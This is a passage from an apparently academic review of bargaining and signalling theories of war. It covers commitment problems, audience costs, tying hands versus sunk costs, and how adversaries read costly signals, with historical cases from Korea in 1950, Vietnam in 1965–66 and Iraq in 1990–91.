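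A would rather hand over all of today's 100 and 11 of tomorrow's than fight, since that would leave it 89, compared with 70 from war. A may sincerely intend to pay the 11, but B worries about what A will do once it no longer needs to pay, and a costly display of goodwill today does not change that. A government that asks for guarantees, as Iran did in 2026, may have this kind of worry.

The result depends partly on who names tomorrow's terms. In Powell's own model of a rising rival, the declining state does. B could then offer A the 80 that A would expect from a war tomorrow and keep 20 for itself, so peace would be worth up to 120 to B and it would not attack. Powell's general condition covers this more demanding case. If M stands for what a state can secure by fighting, and both sides value tomorrow as much as today, war follows when

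M_A(tomorrow) − M_A(today) > 200 − [M_A(today) + M_B(today)].

The left side is how much A gains in strength by waiting, and the right side is what the two states save by keeping the peace. In the example these are 80 − 70 = 10 and 200 − 180 = 20, so peace is possible. If B's chance of winning today were 0.7, A's gain would be 30. B would then expect 130 from war and at most 120 from peace, so it would attack no matter which state proposed the terms.

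Fearon described three commitment problems: a rising rival, a large advantage in striking first, and territory that makes its owner stronger. Powell showed that sudden shifts in power cause all three. A state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and one that gives up a mountain pass will bargain from a weaker position next time. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning leads to war in each of Powell's models. For territory, a smaller shift is enough if the state demanding more also names the terms. But Fearon found that if power changes smoothly with each piece of land, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and there is no war.

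Powell treats indivisible prizes in the same way. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots for it, with each claimant's odds matching their chance of winning a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

He adds a separate mechanism in which threats work but cost too much to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to do the Soviet Union more damage than the Soviet Union could hope to do in return. Eisenhower feared that paying for this indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have thought deterrence would succeed, but considered attacking anyway. The United States did not attack, so the letter shows only that a leader took the idea seriously.

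### Objections to the commitment argument

The example relies on a drop from 0.6 to 0.1 between one period and the next, and economic growth rarely changes the odds that quickly. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that such large shifts usually follow a decision to arm, for instance by building nuclear weapons. If rivals could see the programme, the threat of attack would normally deter it. Preventive war becomes likely when they cannot tell whether a programme exists, so hidden information still matters, and inspections could prevent a war.

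Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a different objection, that existing versions of the theory explain why wars start but not how they end. In the example, B's victory settles the dispute for both periods. If victory secured only today's 100 and A recovered by tomorrow, B would expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from attacking and would prefer peace. The loser survives most wars, so a declining state has to consider how long a victory would last.

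Some signals do bind the sender. A's promise to pay B would hold if A's voters would impose a penalty greater than 11 on a leader who broke it. But those voters would have to punish their own leader for taking more from a weakened rival. The experiments Yoder cites give little reason to expect this, because audience costs in them were weaker for assurances than for threats.

### What would tell the arguments apart

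If Jervis and Mercer are right, two officials who see the same deployment and agree on the military balance should still interpret the deployment differently if they already held different views of the adversary. A single official should also attribute an adversary's firmness to its character and an equally costly retreat to its circumstances. Press's argument gives no reason to expect either pattern. Experiments can test for both by showing the same signal to different people.

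If Press is right, belief in a threat will change with the forces available and the stakes, even when the sender's words and record stay the same. Opponents should find a state's threats more credible after it doubles its army, even if it bluffed last year. If officials agree about the military balance but still disagree about whether to believe a threat, that is evidence against his argument.

Powell's argument implies that better information will not prevent some wars, and may make them more likely by showing a government that it faces an opponent it would rather fight. A change in the expected balance of power can prevent these wars even if neither side changes its view of the other's intentions. In the two-period example, if B's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would have to leave B 20 tomorrow. Peace would then be worth 120 to B, so B would not attack.

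These effects rarely occur separately in real crises. On the afternoon of 25 August 1939, Hitler ordered the attack on Poland for the next morning. He cancelled the order within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. The British commitment may have made him hesitate, but the news from Italy changed the balance of power at the same moment. On 31 August, according to his army chief of staff, he still expected Britain and France not to strike.

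By the summer of 1940 Hitler knew that Britain was standing firm, and he attacked it for that reason. Powell infers that uncertainty affected when the two countries fought more than whether they would. The inference is plausible because Hitler was set on conquest in the east. But Germany attacked Britain just after defeating France, so its choice in 1940 cannot show what Hitler would have done in 1939 if he had been certain that Britain would fight.

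## Do leaders pay for backing down, and does that make their threats work?

According to the theory of tying hands, an adversary can believe a public threat because voters will punish the leader who abandons it. The theory rests on three claims: that voters punish leaders who back down, that leaders expect this punishment, and that adversaries believe threats because of it. Researchers have tested the first claim most thoroughly, since they can survey voters. The other two concern what a few powerful people thought during a crisis, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

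### Whether voters punish an empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. About 1,100 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out with American troops but never sent any. The invader won either way, so the versions differed only in the threat. Disapproval was 33 percent when the president stayed out and 49 percent when he made the empty threat, an audience cost of 16 percentage points. This cost appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew when the president escalated further before backing down.

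Researchers have since found similar penalties in other countries, including China and Russia. *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, an experiment with 2,235 people, found them in Britain too, though their size varied.

However, this drop in approval may not be a punishment for breaking one's word. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in a 2016 article, summarised in *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, that some voters punish a leader for threatening force in the first place. To separate the two reactions, researchers need to ask voters about a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose 33 percent of voters disapprove of a president who stays out, 41 percent of one who threatens and fights, and 49 percent of one who threatens and retreats (the 41 percent is invented). Half of the 16-point penalty is then for belligerence and half for inconsistency.

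Voters may punish a leader for making a threat or for failing to carry it out, but only the second penalty, for inconsistency, gives him a reason to fight. He loses support for an unpopular threat whether he fights or retreats. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that hawkish voters mostly object to the retreat and dovish voters to the threat, so a leader who relies on doves may lose little by backing down.

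A good excuse can also reduce the punishment. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which a president lost support both for backing out of a threat and for entering a conflict he had promised to stay out of. He lost less if he cited new information. In Chaudoin's (2012) experiment on broken trade agreements, people with no opinion on trade policy reacted to the broken commitment, but those who already supported or opposed free trade hardly did.

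The Syrian crisis of 2013 fits this pattern. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line in August 2012. After a large chemical attack a year later, he prepared to strike, asked Congress for authority, and then accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons. In polls at the time, more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them, so many voters who disliked Obama breaking his word probably liked the result.

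Even a large penalty for backing down won't make a threat credible if the leader expects a larger penalty for fighting. A leader who would lose 16 points of approval by backing down but expects to lose 25 in a long war will still prefer to back down, and an adversary who knows this can ignore the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the two penalties. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

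Sawada and colleagues read the literature similarly. They find good evidence that audience costs exist, but thinner evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader. The size matters a great deal because in their model, described earlier, a defender with a weak audience can do worse than one with no audience at all.

Surveys about hypothetical crises can't settle whether voters punish backing down heavily enough to make leaders' threats credible, because real voters follow their party and weigh other issues. The best evidence would come from polls taken before and after several real retreats, compared with polls on leaders who stayed out of similar disputes without making threats. If the leaders who backed down lost clearly more support than those who stayed out, and more than leaders who fought unpopular wars, the penalty would be large enough to make threats credible.

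### Whether leaders expect to be punished

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) lists expectations as a separate foundation of audience costs, along with attitudes and institutions. A penalty that a leader doesn't foresee cannot affect what he does.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for signs of audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. In their 2011 article, subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound", they explain that leaders think it imprudent to make threats that leave no way out. They also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's words, and that voters who worry about national honour will resent a humiliating concession even if the leader never made a threat. They found that audience costs played a secondary part in a few cases where the public was already hawkish. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied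 about a dozen crises between great powers and reported in 2012 that there was little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

Leaders' vague threats are ambiguous evidence that they fear voters will punish them for backing down. A leader who expected no penalty for an empty threat could make as many as he liked, so his vagueness may reflect that fear. But he may only be keeping his options open in case the war looks worse later.

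Kennedy's position in October 1962 is just as hard to interpret. In September he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. In Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, the president agrees with his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. Historians are unlikely to find a much clearer statement of a leader's fear of punishment at home. But Congress might have turned on a president who accepted Soviet missiles ninety miles from Florida even if he had never warned against them.

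Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs, if they work, are rarely observed. In Fearon's model, a leader who would suffer badly for an empty threat never makes one. This can mislead a historian. Suppose that 100 leaders each face a dispute they would not fight over. Half would lose 30 points of approval if an adversary exposed them as bluffing, and half would lose 5. The first group makes no threats. Twenty leaders from the second group bluff, and adversaries call half of the bluffs. The historian finds ten leaders who backed down and lost 5 points each, and concludes that audience costs are trivial, although the 100 leaders would have lost an average of 17.5 points if they had all been exposed as bluffing.

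Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang tried to get around this problem in a 2015 article by estimating the penalties that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They used a model of a crisis to work out what penalties would make it sensible for leaders to threaten, give in or fight as they did in the historical record. They found audience costs under many kinds of government and larger ones in democracies, in some cases large enough to make war preferable to a concession. But they assumed that both sides know about the penalty and respond to it rationally, so their estimates can't be used to test whether the two sides did.

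The reply explains why leaders seldom retreat from clear threats, and why those who do seldom suffer for it, but not why leaders who stood firm left so little evidence that they did so because they had given their word. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the historians' doubts about the theory but are not convinced by the historians' evidence. They argue that researchers need to find the mechanism itself at work, and accept that historical cases may be better suited to this than statistics.

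Even a few private records could be strong evidence that public promises make it harder for leaders to back down. They would have to show a leader who found a concession acceptable but refused to make it because he had publicly promised not to. Records of leaders who dismissed the worry about breaking such a promise, even with a hawkish public watching, would be strong evidence against the idea.

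### Whether adversaries take any notice

Fearon's 1994 article used Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba as an example of a leader creating audience costs. The speech could have worked this way only if Khrushchev understood that Kennedy could no longer retreat without suffering politically at home. Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account, and Snyder and Borghard found that he acted as though he did not understand Kennedy's position. Khrushchev did back down, but the American military had also gone on alert and the risk of an invasion had grown.

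Ordinary people do seem to understand the idea. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, reversed Tomz's experiment by asking people in the threatened country what they thought would happen to the leader making the threat. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a scenario set in 2035, in which "Country A" objected to an American base in a neighbouring state. Country A's leader either said nothing or threatened to remove the base by force, and eventually took no action in either case. Some respondents read that Country A was a democracy, and others that it was a dictatorship.

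| | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the leader's expected approval at home after an empty threat | 27.1 points | 30.0 points |
| Rise in the share who thought an attack likely after the threat | 21.8 points | 23.7 points |

The differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. Respondents expected a dictator's public to disapprove of a retreat about as much as a democracy's public would, and they found the two leaders' threats about equally believable.

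This supports part of the claim about adversaries. The respondents expected the leader to suffer and took his threat seriously, but they may have believed it for another reason, such as his reputation abroad. To show that the expected penalty made the threat more believable, an experiment would have to lead some respondents to expect a larger penalty than others, then check whether they believed the threat more. Takei and colleagues intended the type of government to change the expected penalty, but it did not. They also asked respondents directly about the leader's approval at home, which a government under threat might never consider.

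Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, describes a real case in which an adversary apparently did take notice. In 2012 China and the Philippines confronted each other over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chubb argues that a wave of nationalist anger on the Chinese internet helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the reef. China was also far stronger at sea, which might explain the outcome by itself.

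If adversaries take audience costs into account, and democratic leaders face higher ones, threats by democracies should succeed more often. Several early statistical studies seemed to confirm this. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data in 2012 and found that the most commonly used datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few explicit threats of any kind. The datasets also measured success poorly, for example by counting a threat as successful when the target didn't respond with force, even though the target may still have refused the demand. Using a new dataset of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, which recorded whether the target complied, Downes and Sechser found that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

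An adversary that expects a democracy to stand firm may concede before the democracy threatens anything, so a list of threats would leave out the easiest successes. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that officials in most autocracies can also punish a leader who backs down. If she is right, comparing democracies with autocracies is a poor way to compare high audience costs with low ones. Downes and Sechser's result is strong evidence against a special democratic advantage, but only indirect evidence against audience costs.

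Audience costs also have a theoretical limit, because they can reveal resolve only where a threat might end in war. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) models a mediator who is determined to prevent war whatever the two leaders say. Since no claim can lead to fighting, each leader makes the claim that brings the best settlement after allowing for any penalty at home, so the mediator learns nothing about their resolve. Audience costs then have no effect on whether a peaceful settlement exists, which depends only on whether there is enough to satisfy both sides at their strongest. In the earlier example of A and B, 100 was enough because together they could expect at most 88 from war.

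Two recent works review the evidence as a whole. *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory* (Hoshiro 2026) does so in terms of correlations and mechanisms, the distinction Gartzke and Lupu draw. Shiping Tang's 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations* is a "quasi-metaanalysis" that uses Bayesian logic to combine historical cases. It is therefore evidence about what leaders and adversaries did in real crises, whereas pooled survey experiments would be evidence about voters.

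An adversary's papers may never mention the other leader's domestic audience. How strongly this counts against the theory of audience costs depends on how often officials would have recorded such reasoning, which is the subject of much of the dispute between historians and theorists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the papers would mention the audience in 40 percent of cases if audience costs worked and in 5 percent if they did not. Silence is then 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. One silent case is weak evidence, but by Bayes' rule ten independent ones would lower a belief in the theory from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If officials rarely wrote down such reasons, so that the 40 percent was really 10, the same ten cases would lower it only to about 37 percent.

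The most convincing evidence would be internal assessments showing that an adversary dismissed a private warning, then took the same warning seriously once the leader made it public, although neither side's forces had changed.

### Troops, treaties and the wish for a way out

States can also try to tie their hands by mobilising troops. Post and Sechser (2024), in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, used new data on coercive threats and found that mobilisation makes compellent threats, which demand that the target change what it is doing, more effective. It probably does so by shifting the local balance of military power, and not by making it more politically damaging to back down.

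This fits Press's view that leaders judge threats by power and interests. It is less damaging to Slantchev's model of mobilisation, in which extra troops tie a government's hands whether or not voters would punish it for backing down. The cleanest test would use public moves that add nothing to the forces on the spot, such as a parade or an exercise far from the disputed area. If these made threats succeed more often, political hand-tying would be the likelier explanation.

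In a 2014 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sechser compared two ways of protecting an ally. A formal alliance ties a nuclear power's hands, because abandoning the ally would damage the nuclear power's reputation. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is closer to a sunk cost. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that countries allied to a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, and that hosting its weapons gave them no clear additional protection. One reason may be that a nuclear power can strike from elsewhere, so moving warheads adds little to what it can do. Nuclear powers may also have sent weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the deployments look less useful than they were.

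Reiter doubts that alliances tie hands at all. He argues in his 2025 book that governments avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into "the wrong war". He examines five methods that Schelling and others described:

| Method | How it would bind a state | What Reiter says states do |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship | War might start by accident | They move forces close to the adversary without creating a real risk of accidental war |
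| Alliances and public promises | Breaking them would ruin the state's reputation | They sign treaties with wording that lets them stay out |
| Small "tripwire" forces abroad | The deaths of these troops would force the state to fight | They send the troops, knowing that they would still have a choice |
| A mad leader | He would carry out a suicidal threat | Some leaders feign madness, but states don't put truly mad ones in power |
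| Automatic retaliation | A machine would act without asking anyone | They do not automate the commitment |

The North Atlantic Treaty is an example of flexible wording. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member commits only to "such action as it deems necessary".

Reiter thinks some methods of tying hands would work if states used them properly, which is why they are so dangerous. Sawada and colleagues cite evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) that people see automated systems as a commitment device. According to Reiter, states generally prefer sunk costs, and when they do tie their hands, they do it as little as possible.

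This is the opposite of Fearon's conclusion that leaders should prefer tying hands. The disagreement is largely about what a government knows when it makes its promise. Suppose tying its hands raises a government's chance of deterring an attack from 60 to 80 percent, and the prize is worth 10. The expected gain is 2. If the attack comes anyway, there is an even chance that the war will turn out 30 worse for the government than giving in. Otherwise the two are equally good. The expected loss from having no way out is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3, so the government should keep its hands free. In Fearon's model, the government already knows how bad a war would be, so it has less reason to value a way out.

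Reiter's evidence about treaty wording does not fully answer Fuhrmann and Sechser. Even under a flexible treaty, a government that legally uses an escape clause may look unreliable to its other allies. An alliance might also deter attacks because it shows adversaries which countries a nuclear power cares about, or because allied armies train together. Comparing strict treaties with loose ones could help separate these explanations. If, among allies of similar strength and importance, those with strict treaties were attacked less often, the binding promise would explain part of the deterrence.

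## Do adversaries read a costly signal as it was meant?

Signalling models usually assume that the receiver notices a signal, recognises what the sender gave up or risked by sending it, and works out what kind of sender would do that. A real receiver can fail at any of these steps, or get them all right and still refuse to give way because something else matters more to him.

### Paid threats and free ones in the laboratory

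Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, turned the logic of sunk costs into a game for money. A sender threatens to fight over a prize, and a receiver either stays out or confronts him. Half the senders are resolved and always fight when confronted, while the rest never do. Only the sender knows which kind he is. He can send the threat free or attach a sunk cost of 2 points to it. Before that cost, the payoffs are:

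| | Receiver stays out | Receiver confronts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved sender | Sender 10, receiver 6 | Sender 4, receiver 2 |
| Unresolved sender | Sender 3, receiver 6 | Sender 2, receiver 10 |

An unresolved sender gets at most 1 if he pays and at least 2 if he doesn't, so he should never pay. A receiver who sees a paid threat should therefore conclude that the sender is resolved, and stay out.

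Quek ran the game online with 339 American adults and in a laboratory with 64 MIT students, who played three rounds. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Online, 30 percent of resolved senders paid, compared with 11 percent of unresolved ones. In the laboratory, the figures were 49 and 10 percent. Receivers hardly responded to whether the sender had paid. Online, 55 percent stayed out after a paid threat and 51 percent after a free one. In the laboratory, the figures were 71 and 56 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with only 96 decisions. In a 2016 article on these experiments, Quek calls this mismatch between senders and receivers a sender–receiver gap.

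Both sides lost points because of this gap. Resolved senders sent 82 percent of the paid threats in the laboratory, so a receiver who confronted one earned 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 10 = 3.4 points on average, compared with 6 for staying out. Resolved senders also lost by paying. They paid 2 points to raise the chance of keeping the receiver out by 15 percentage points. Keeping the receiver out was worth 6 points to them, so the expected gain was only 0.9 points.

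These results don't prove that sunk costs have no effect, and Quek doesn't claim they do. When he asked the MIT students afterwards how likely the sender was to be resolved, they rated paid threats 3.8 and free threats 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, so some of them had recognized that paying suggested resolve but hadn't acted on it. The online players rated the two kinds of threat almost the same. Quek suggests that the receiver has the harder job because he has to imagine both types of sender, while the sender knows his own type.

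Quek gave another group of online receivers no information about what each type of sender stood to gain, so they could not reason as the model requires. They still responded to paid threats at least as much as the other receivers did. After a paid threat, 62 percent stayed out, compared with 45 percent after a free one, though chance could again explain the difference. This result is awkward for the theory in a different way, because if people do respond to sunk costs, they may be following a hunch that anyone who pays must be serious.

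Quek also tried a more realistic version, in which 635 Americans read about a country that had mobilised its army over a disputed territory. Telling them that the mobilisation was "very costly" did not make the country's threat more believable, but telling them that a war would not be very costly raised the average rating from about 4.6 to 5.4 out of 6. This broadly fits Press's view that leaders judge threats by power and interests. But the ratings were already near the top of the scale, so there was little room for a costly mobilisation to raise them.

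### Who is reading

Politicians might be better than students at reading a costly signal as it was meant. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and on ordinary citizens. Both groups thought a country was more resolved when it tied its hands or sank costs.

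This appears to contradict Quek, probably because the two studies measured different things. Quek compared a costly threat with the same threat made at no cost. Someone who reads that a country has mobilised is more likely to compare it with a country that has done nothing, and mobilisation also improves the odds of winning. The Knesset sample had fewer than a hundred legislators, so it is better evidence that politicians respond to such signals than of how strongly they respond.

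The legislators also disagreed about how credible a signal was. Their judgments depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on how much military or political experience they had. A sender therefore can't assume that an experienced opponent will read a signal correctly, and may need to know which faction that opponent belongs to.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, found a similar pattern for reassurance in two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting observer goes from 60 to 80 percent confident in a rival's good faith, while a suspicious one goes from 20 to 22 percent. Both become more confident, but they disagree more than before, and the suspicious one is probably the person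 the sender most needed to convince.

The two observers in the border fortress example disagreed because they held different beliefs about the rival's finances, so better information could have settled the matter. Kertzer and his co-authors describe a disagreement that is harder to resolve, because people judge how costly a concession was partly by whether they like what it implies.

People believe hostile signals more readily than conciliatory ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as good evidence of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as conciliatory.

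### What moved the White House over Berlin

Experiments leave out most of the material a government has to interpret. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) includes this material by analysing more than 18,000 declassified American documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev repeatedly demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin.

They took Soviet public statements from the American government's translations of broadcasts and press releases, Soviet private statements from State Department cables about conversations with Soviet officials, and evidence of American beliefs from internal White House papers. They read a sample of the documents for signs that the Soviet Union would use force over Berlin, trained a statistical model to reproduce their judgements, and applied it to the rest week by week. They also found 91 hostile actions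 in newspaper reports.

Under the usual theory, public statements should count at least as much as actions, and private statements should count least. Katagiri and Min found that actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Compared with actions, neither kind of statement had much effect. They attribute this to noise. The translation service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, many aimed at several audiences at once, and officials had other things to read. Of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

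The finding about actions does not fully support costly signalling, because 81 of the 91 actions were stoppages or detentions of Western convoys and transports, which cost almost nothing to carry out but are hard to miss. The comparison between public and private words is also slightly unfair, because American diplomats had already chosen which private remarks were worth a cable, and nobody had filtered the broadcasts to the same degree.

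A larger limitation is that the study measures whether a signal influenced the White House, not whether the White House understood it. Katagiri and Min cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who concluded that Khrushchev's first ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". An official who mistook the ultimatum for a settled plan would still count as influenced in the data.

Katagiri and Min also describe a costly public signal that was misread. Late on 24 October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops to the Middle East. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom decided that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Katagiri and Min treat this as a case of public signals misleading and private ones repairing the damage. But they classify the Soviet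 threat that set off the alert as public, when it came in a private letter from Brezhnev to Nixon, so private messages can cause alarm too.

### Leaders and their analysts look at different things

Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* examines which evidence people in government used to judge an adversary's intentions. She studied British records on Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American records on the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Political leaders relied on vivid events and their own impressions from meetings, and tended to interpret both to fit what they already believed. Intelligence services mostly counted weapons and troops, because that was their expertise.

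During Reagan's second term, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, came to trust Gorbachev largely by dealing with him in person, while American intelligence stayed focused on what Soviet forces could do. Carter's view of the Soviet Union hardened after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, a costly act that was impossible to overlook.

This complicates the advice to make signals costly. Withdrawing tank divisions may persuade an adversary's analysts but not its leader, while a frank conversation may do the reverse. Since the leader and the analysts will then argue with each other, a government may have to use both. Yarhi-Milo studied only two pairs of countries, and documents record what people said they relied on, which may differ from what convinced them. Still, her evidence is hard to reconcile with most models, which assume a single, uniform receiver.

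The signals in the next three cases failed in different ways. In each case, the receiver's records help show whether it missed the signal, disbelieved it, or believed it and acted against it anyway.

### China's warning through Panikkar, 1950

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces were driving the North Korean army back towards the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Zhou told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if South Korean troops crossed alone. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so the message travelled through India and Britain and reached Washington the same day.

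The Chinese warning reached Washington clearly enough. U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, advised against treating it as pure bluff and suggested sending only South Korean troops north. His superiors disagreed. President Truman distrusted the messenger, whom he thought too friendly to the Chinese communists, and officials suspected that Beijing was trying to influence a coming vote at the United Nations. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told British officials on 4 October that the Chinese were risking nothing, since they could disown a private talk with an ambassador, and that they would have to put more on the table if they wanted to join the poker game.

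That is the theory of costly signals, which a practitioner stated years before anyone modeled it. By Kydd's account, Panikkar was also the wrong kind of mediator. The United States had reason to believe a warning from someone who wanted it to succeed, but Panikkar seemed to want it to fail.

American troops crossed the parallel within days, and Chinese troops entered Korea on 19 October, so Acheson was wrong to think the threat empty. But Chinese and Russian documents released since the Cold War show that China's leaders had not finally decided to fight on the night Zhou spoke to Panikkar. They agreed to it in principle on 5 October, Mao suspended the order on the 12th after learning that Soviet aircraft would not cover his troops, and they confirmed the decision on the 13th.

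The historian Chen Jian argues in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao had been leaning towards intervention since the summer and wanted more from it than a halt at the 38th parallel. If so, believing Zhou's warning might only have delayed the clash.

### Bombing and a pause in Vietnam, 1965–66

In March 1965, President Johnson's government began bombing North Vietnam, intending the campaign as both a threat and an assurance. It started with limited targets and worked slowly towards more valuable ones, to show Hanoi that worse would follow unless it stopped supporting the insurgency in the South, and that it still had plenty left to lose. A Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, had already carried a warning to Prime Minister Pham Van Dong in June 1964, and came away thinking that Dong had understood it.

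Johnson then stopped the bombing for 37 days, from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966. He sent well-known figures around the world to advertise his wish for talks. Averell Harriman went to Warsaw and other capitals, Arthur Goldberg saw the Pope, and Vice President Hubert Humphrey toured Asia. None of them went to Hanoi. The American ambassador in Rangoon delivered the direct message in a note to the North Vietnamese consul general there.

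Hanoi denounced the pause as a trick. In a letter to other heads of state in late January, Ho Chi Minh called the American search for peace a deception. A Polish envoy, Jerzy Michałowski, had gone to Hanoi that month after Harriman's visit to Warsaw. Polish records of his talks, used by the historian James Hershberg, show that North Vietnamese leaders also refused in private to negotiate under American pressure and expected the war to improve their position, so the public denunciations were more than propaganda for foreign readers.

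Hanoi had some reason to be suspicious of the bombing pause. The United States had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam at the end of 1965 and roughly twice as many a year later. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had recommended a pause on 30 November 1965 partly to give Hanoi a way out, but also to prepare American and foreign opinion for a larger war. An adversary who saw the pause only as preparation for escalation would have missed that it was also a real offer.

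Hanoi does seem to have believed the threat of heavier bombing, and to have decided that reunifying the country was worth enduring it. North Vietnam moved people out of its cities, dispersed its industry and obtained Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, as a government would if it expected more bombing. In December 1965 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to seek a decisive victory in the South in a fairly short time.

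North Vietnamese officials probably did miss the finer gradations. Wallace Thies argued in *When Governments Collide* (1980) that Johnson's government could not control its own actions closely enough to send such finely adjusted signals. Weather, military routine and arguments in Washington all affected which targets American aircraft hit in a given week, so much of the pattern that a North Vietnamese official would have searched for intentions was accidental.

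### Iraq, from Glaspie to Geneva

On 25 July 1990, as Iraqi troops massed on Kuwait's border, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam Hussein in Baghdad. According to the Iraqi transcript, she said the United States had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's with Kuwait. She also asked about the troops and said Washington wanted a peaceful settlement. Three days later President Bush sent Saddam a friendly letter that also favored a peaceful settlement. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

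Many critics have blamed Glaspie for giving Saddam a green light to invade Kuwait. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, later denied that the Iraqis had taken her words that way and called the meeting fairly routine. He had little reason to protect her reputation, though he may have wanted to avoid making his own government look gullible. She could hardly have conveyed a threat to fight for Kuwait, because her government had not made one. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and its only military gesture was a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates.

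By January 1991 the signal to Iraq was strong. The United States had sent about half a million troops to the region, and the United Nations had authorised force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January. On 9 January Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva for more than six hours. He brought a letter from Bush warning Saddam what war would do to Iraq. Aziz read it, said its language was unfit for a message between heads of state, and left it on the table. American aircraft began bombing Iraq eight days later.

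Aziz plainly understood the warning, since he read the letter and refused it because of what it said. It is harder to establish how Saddam interpreted it. *The Mother of All Battles* (2008), Kevin Woods's study of Iraqi records captured in 2003, describes Saddam as expecting to be bombed and thinking he could endure it. He believed that American troops would eventually have to fight on the ground, where heavy losses would break their government's will. He had told Glaspie in July, "Yours is a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle."

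Saddam also doubted that withdrawing from Kuwait would make him safe. Bush had compared him to Hitler and raised the possibility of war crimes trials, and Saddam thought the United States was determined to bring him down. Retreat might also have looked dangerous at home, only two years after a ruinous war with Iran. So Saddam seems to have believed that an attack was coming, misjudged how it would go, and had little faith in the assurance that he would be safe if he withdrew.

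### What a higher cost could have cured

A signal changes an adversary's behaviour only if he notices it, believes it and then finds it decisive. Suppose the chances of these, each given the one before, are 90, 30 and 80 percent. The signal then works 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 22 percent of the time, and doubling the chance of belief doubles this to 43 percent. Now suppose that the adversary notices and believes it 90 percent of the time at each step but finds it decisive in only one case in ten. The signal works 8 percent of the time, and even complete belief would raise that only to 9. (All these numbers are invented.)

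If an adversary has not noticed a signal, spending more on it helps only if the adversary can see the spending. The Berlin convoys suggest that a cheap interruption can get an adversary's attention better than an expensive programme that appears in a budget. The United States tried to signal through fine adjustments to its bombing of North Vietnam, but a plain statement of what it wanted, sent through one reliable channel, would have been more useful than heavier bombing.

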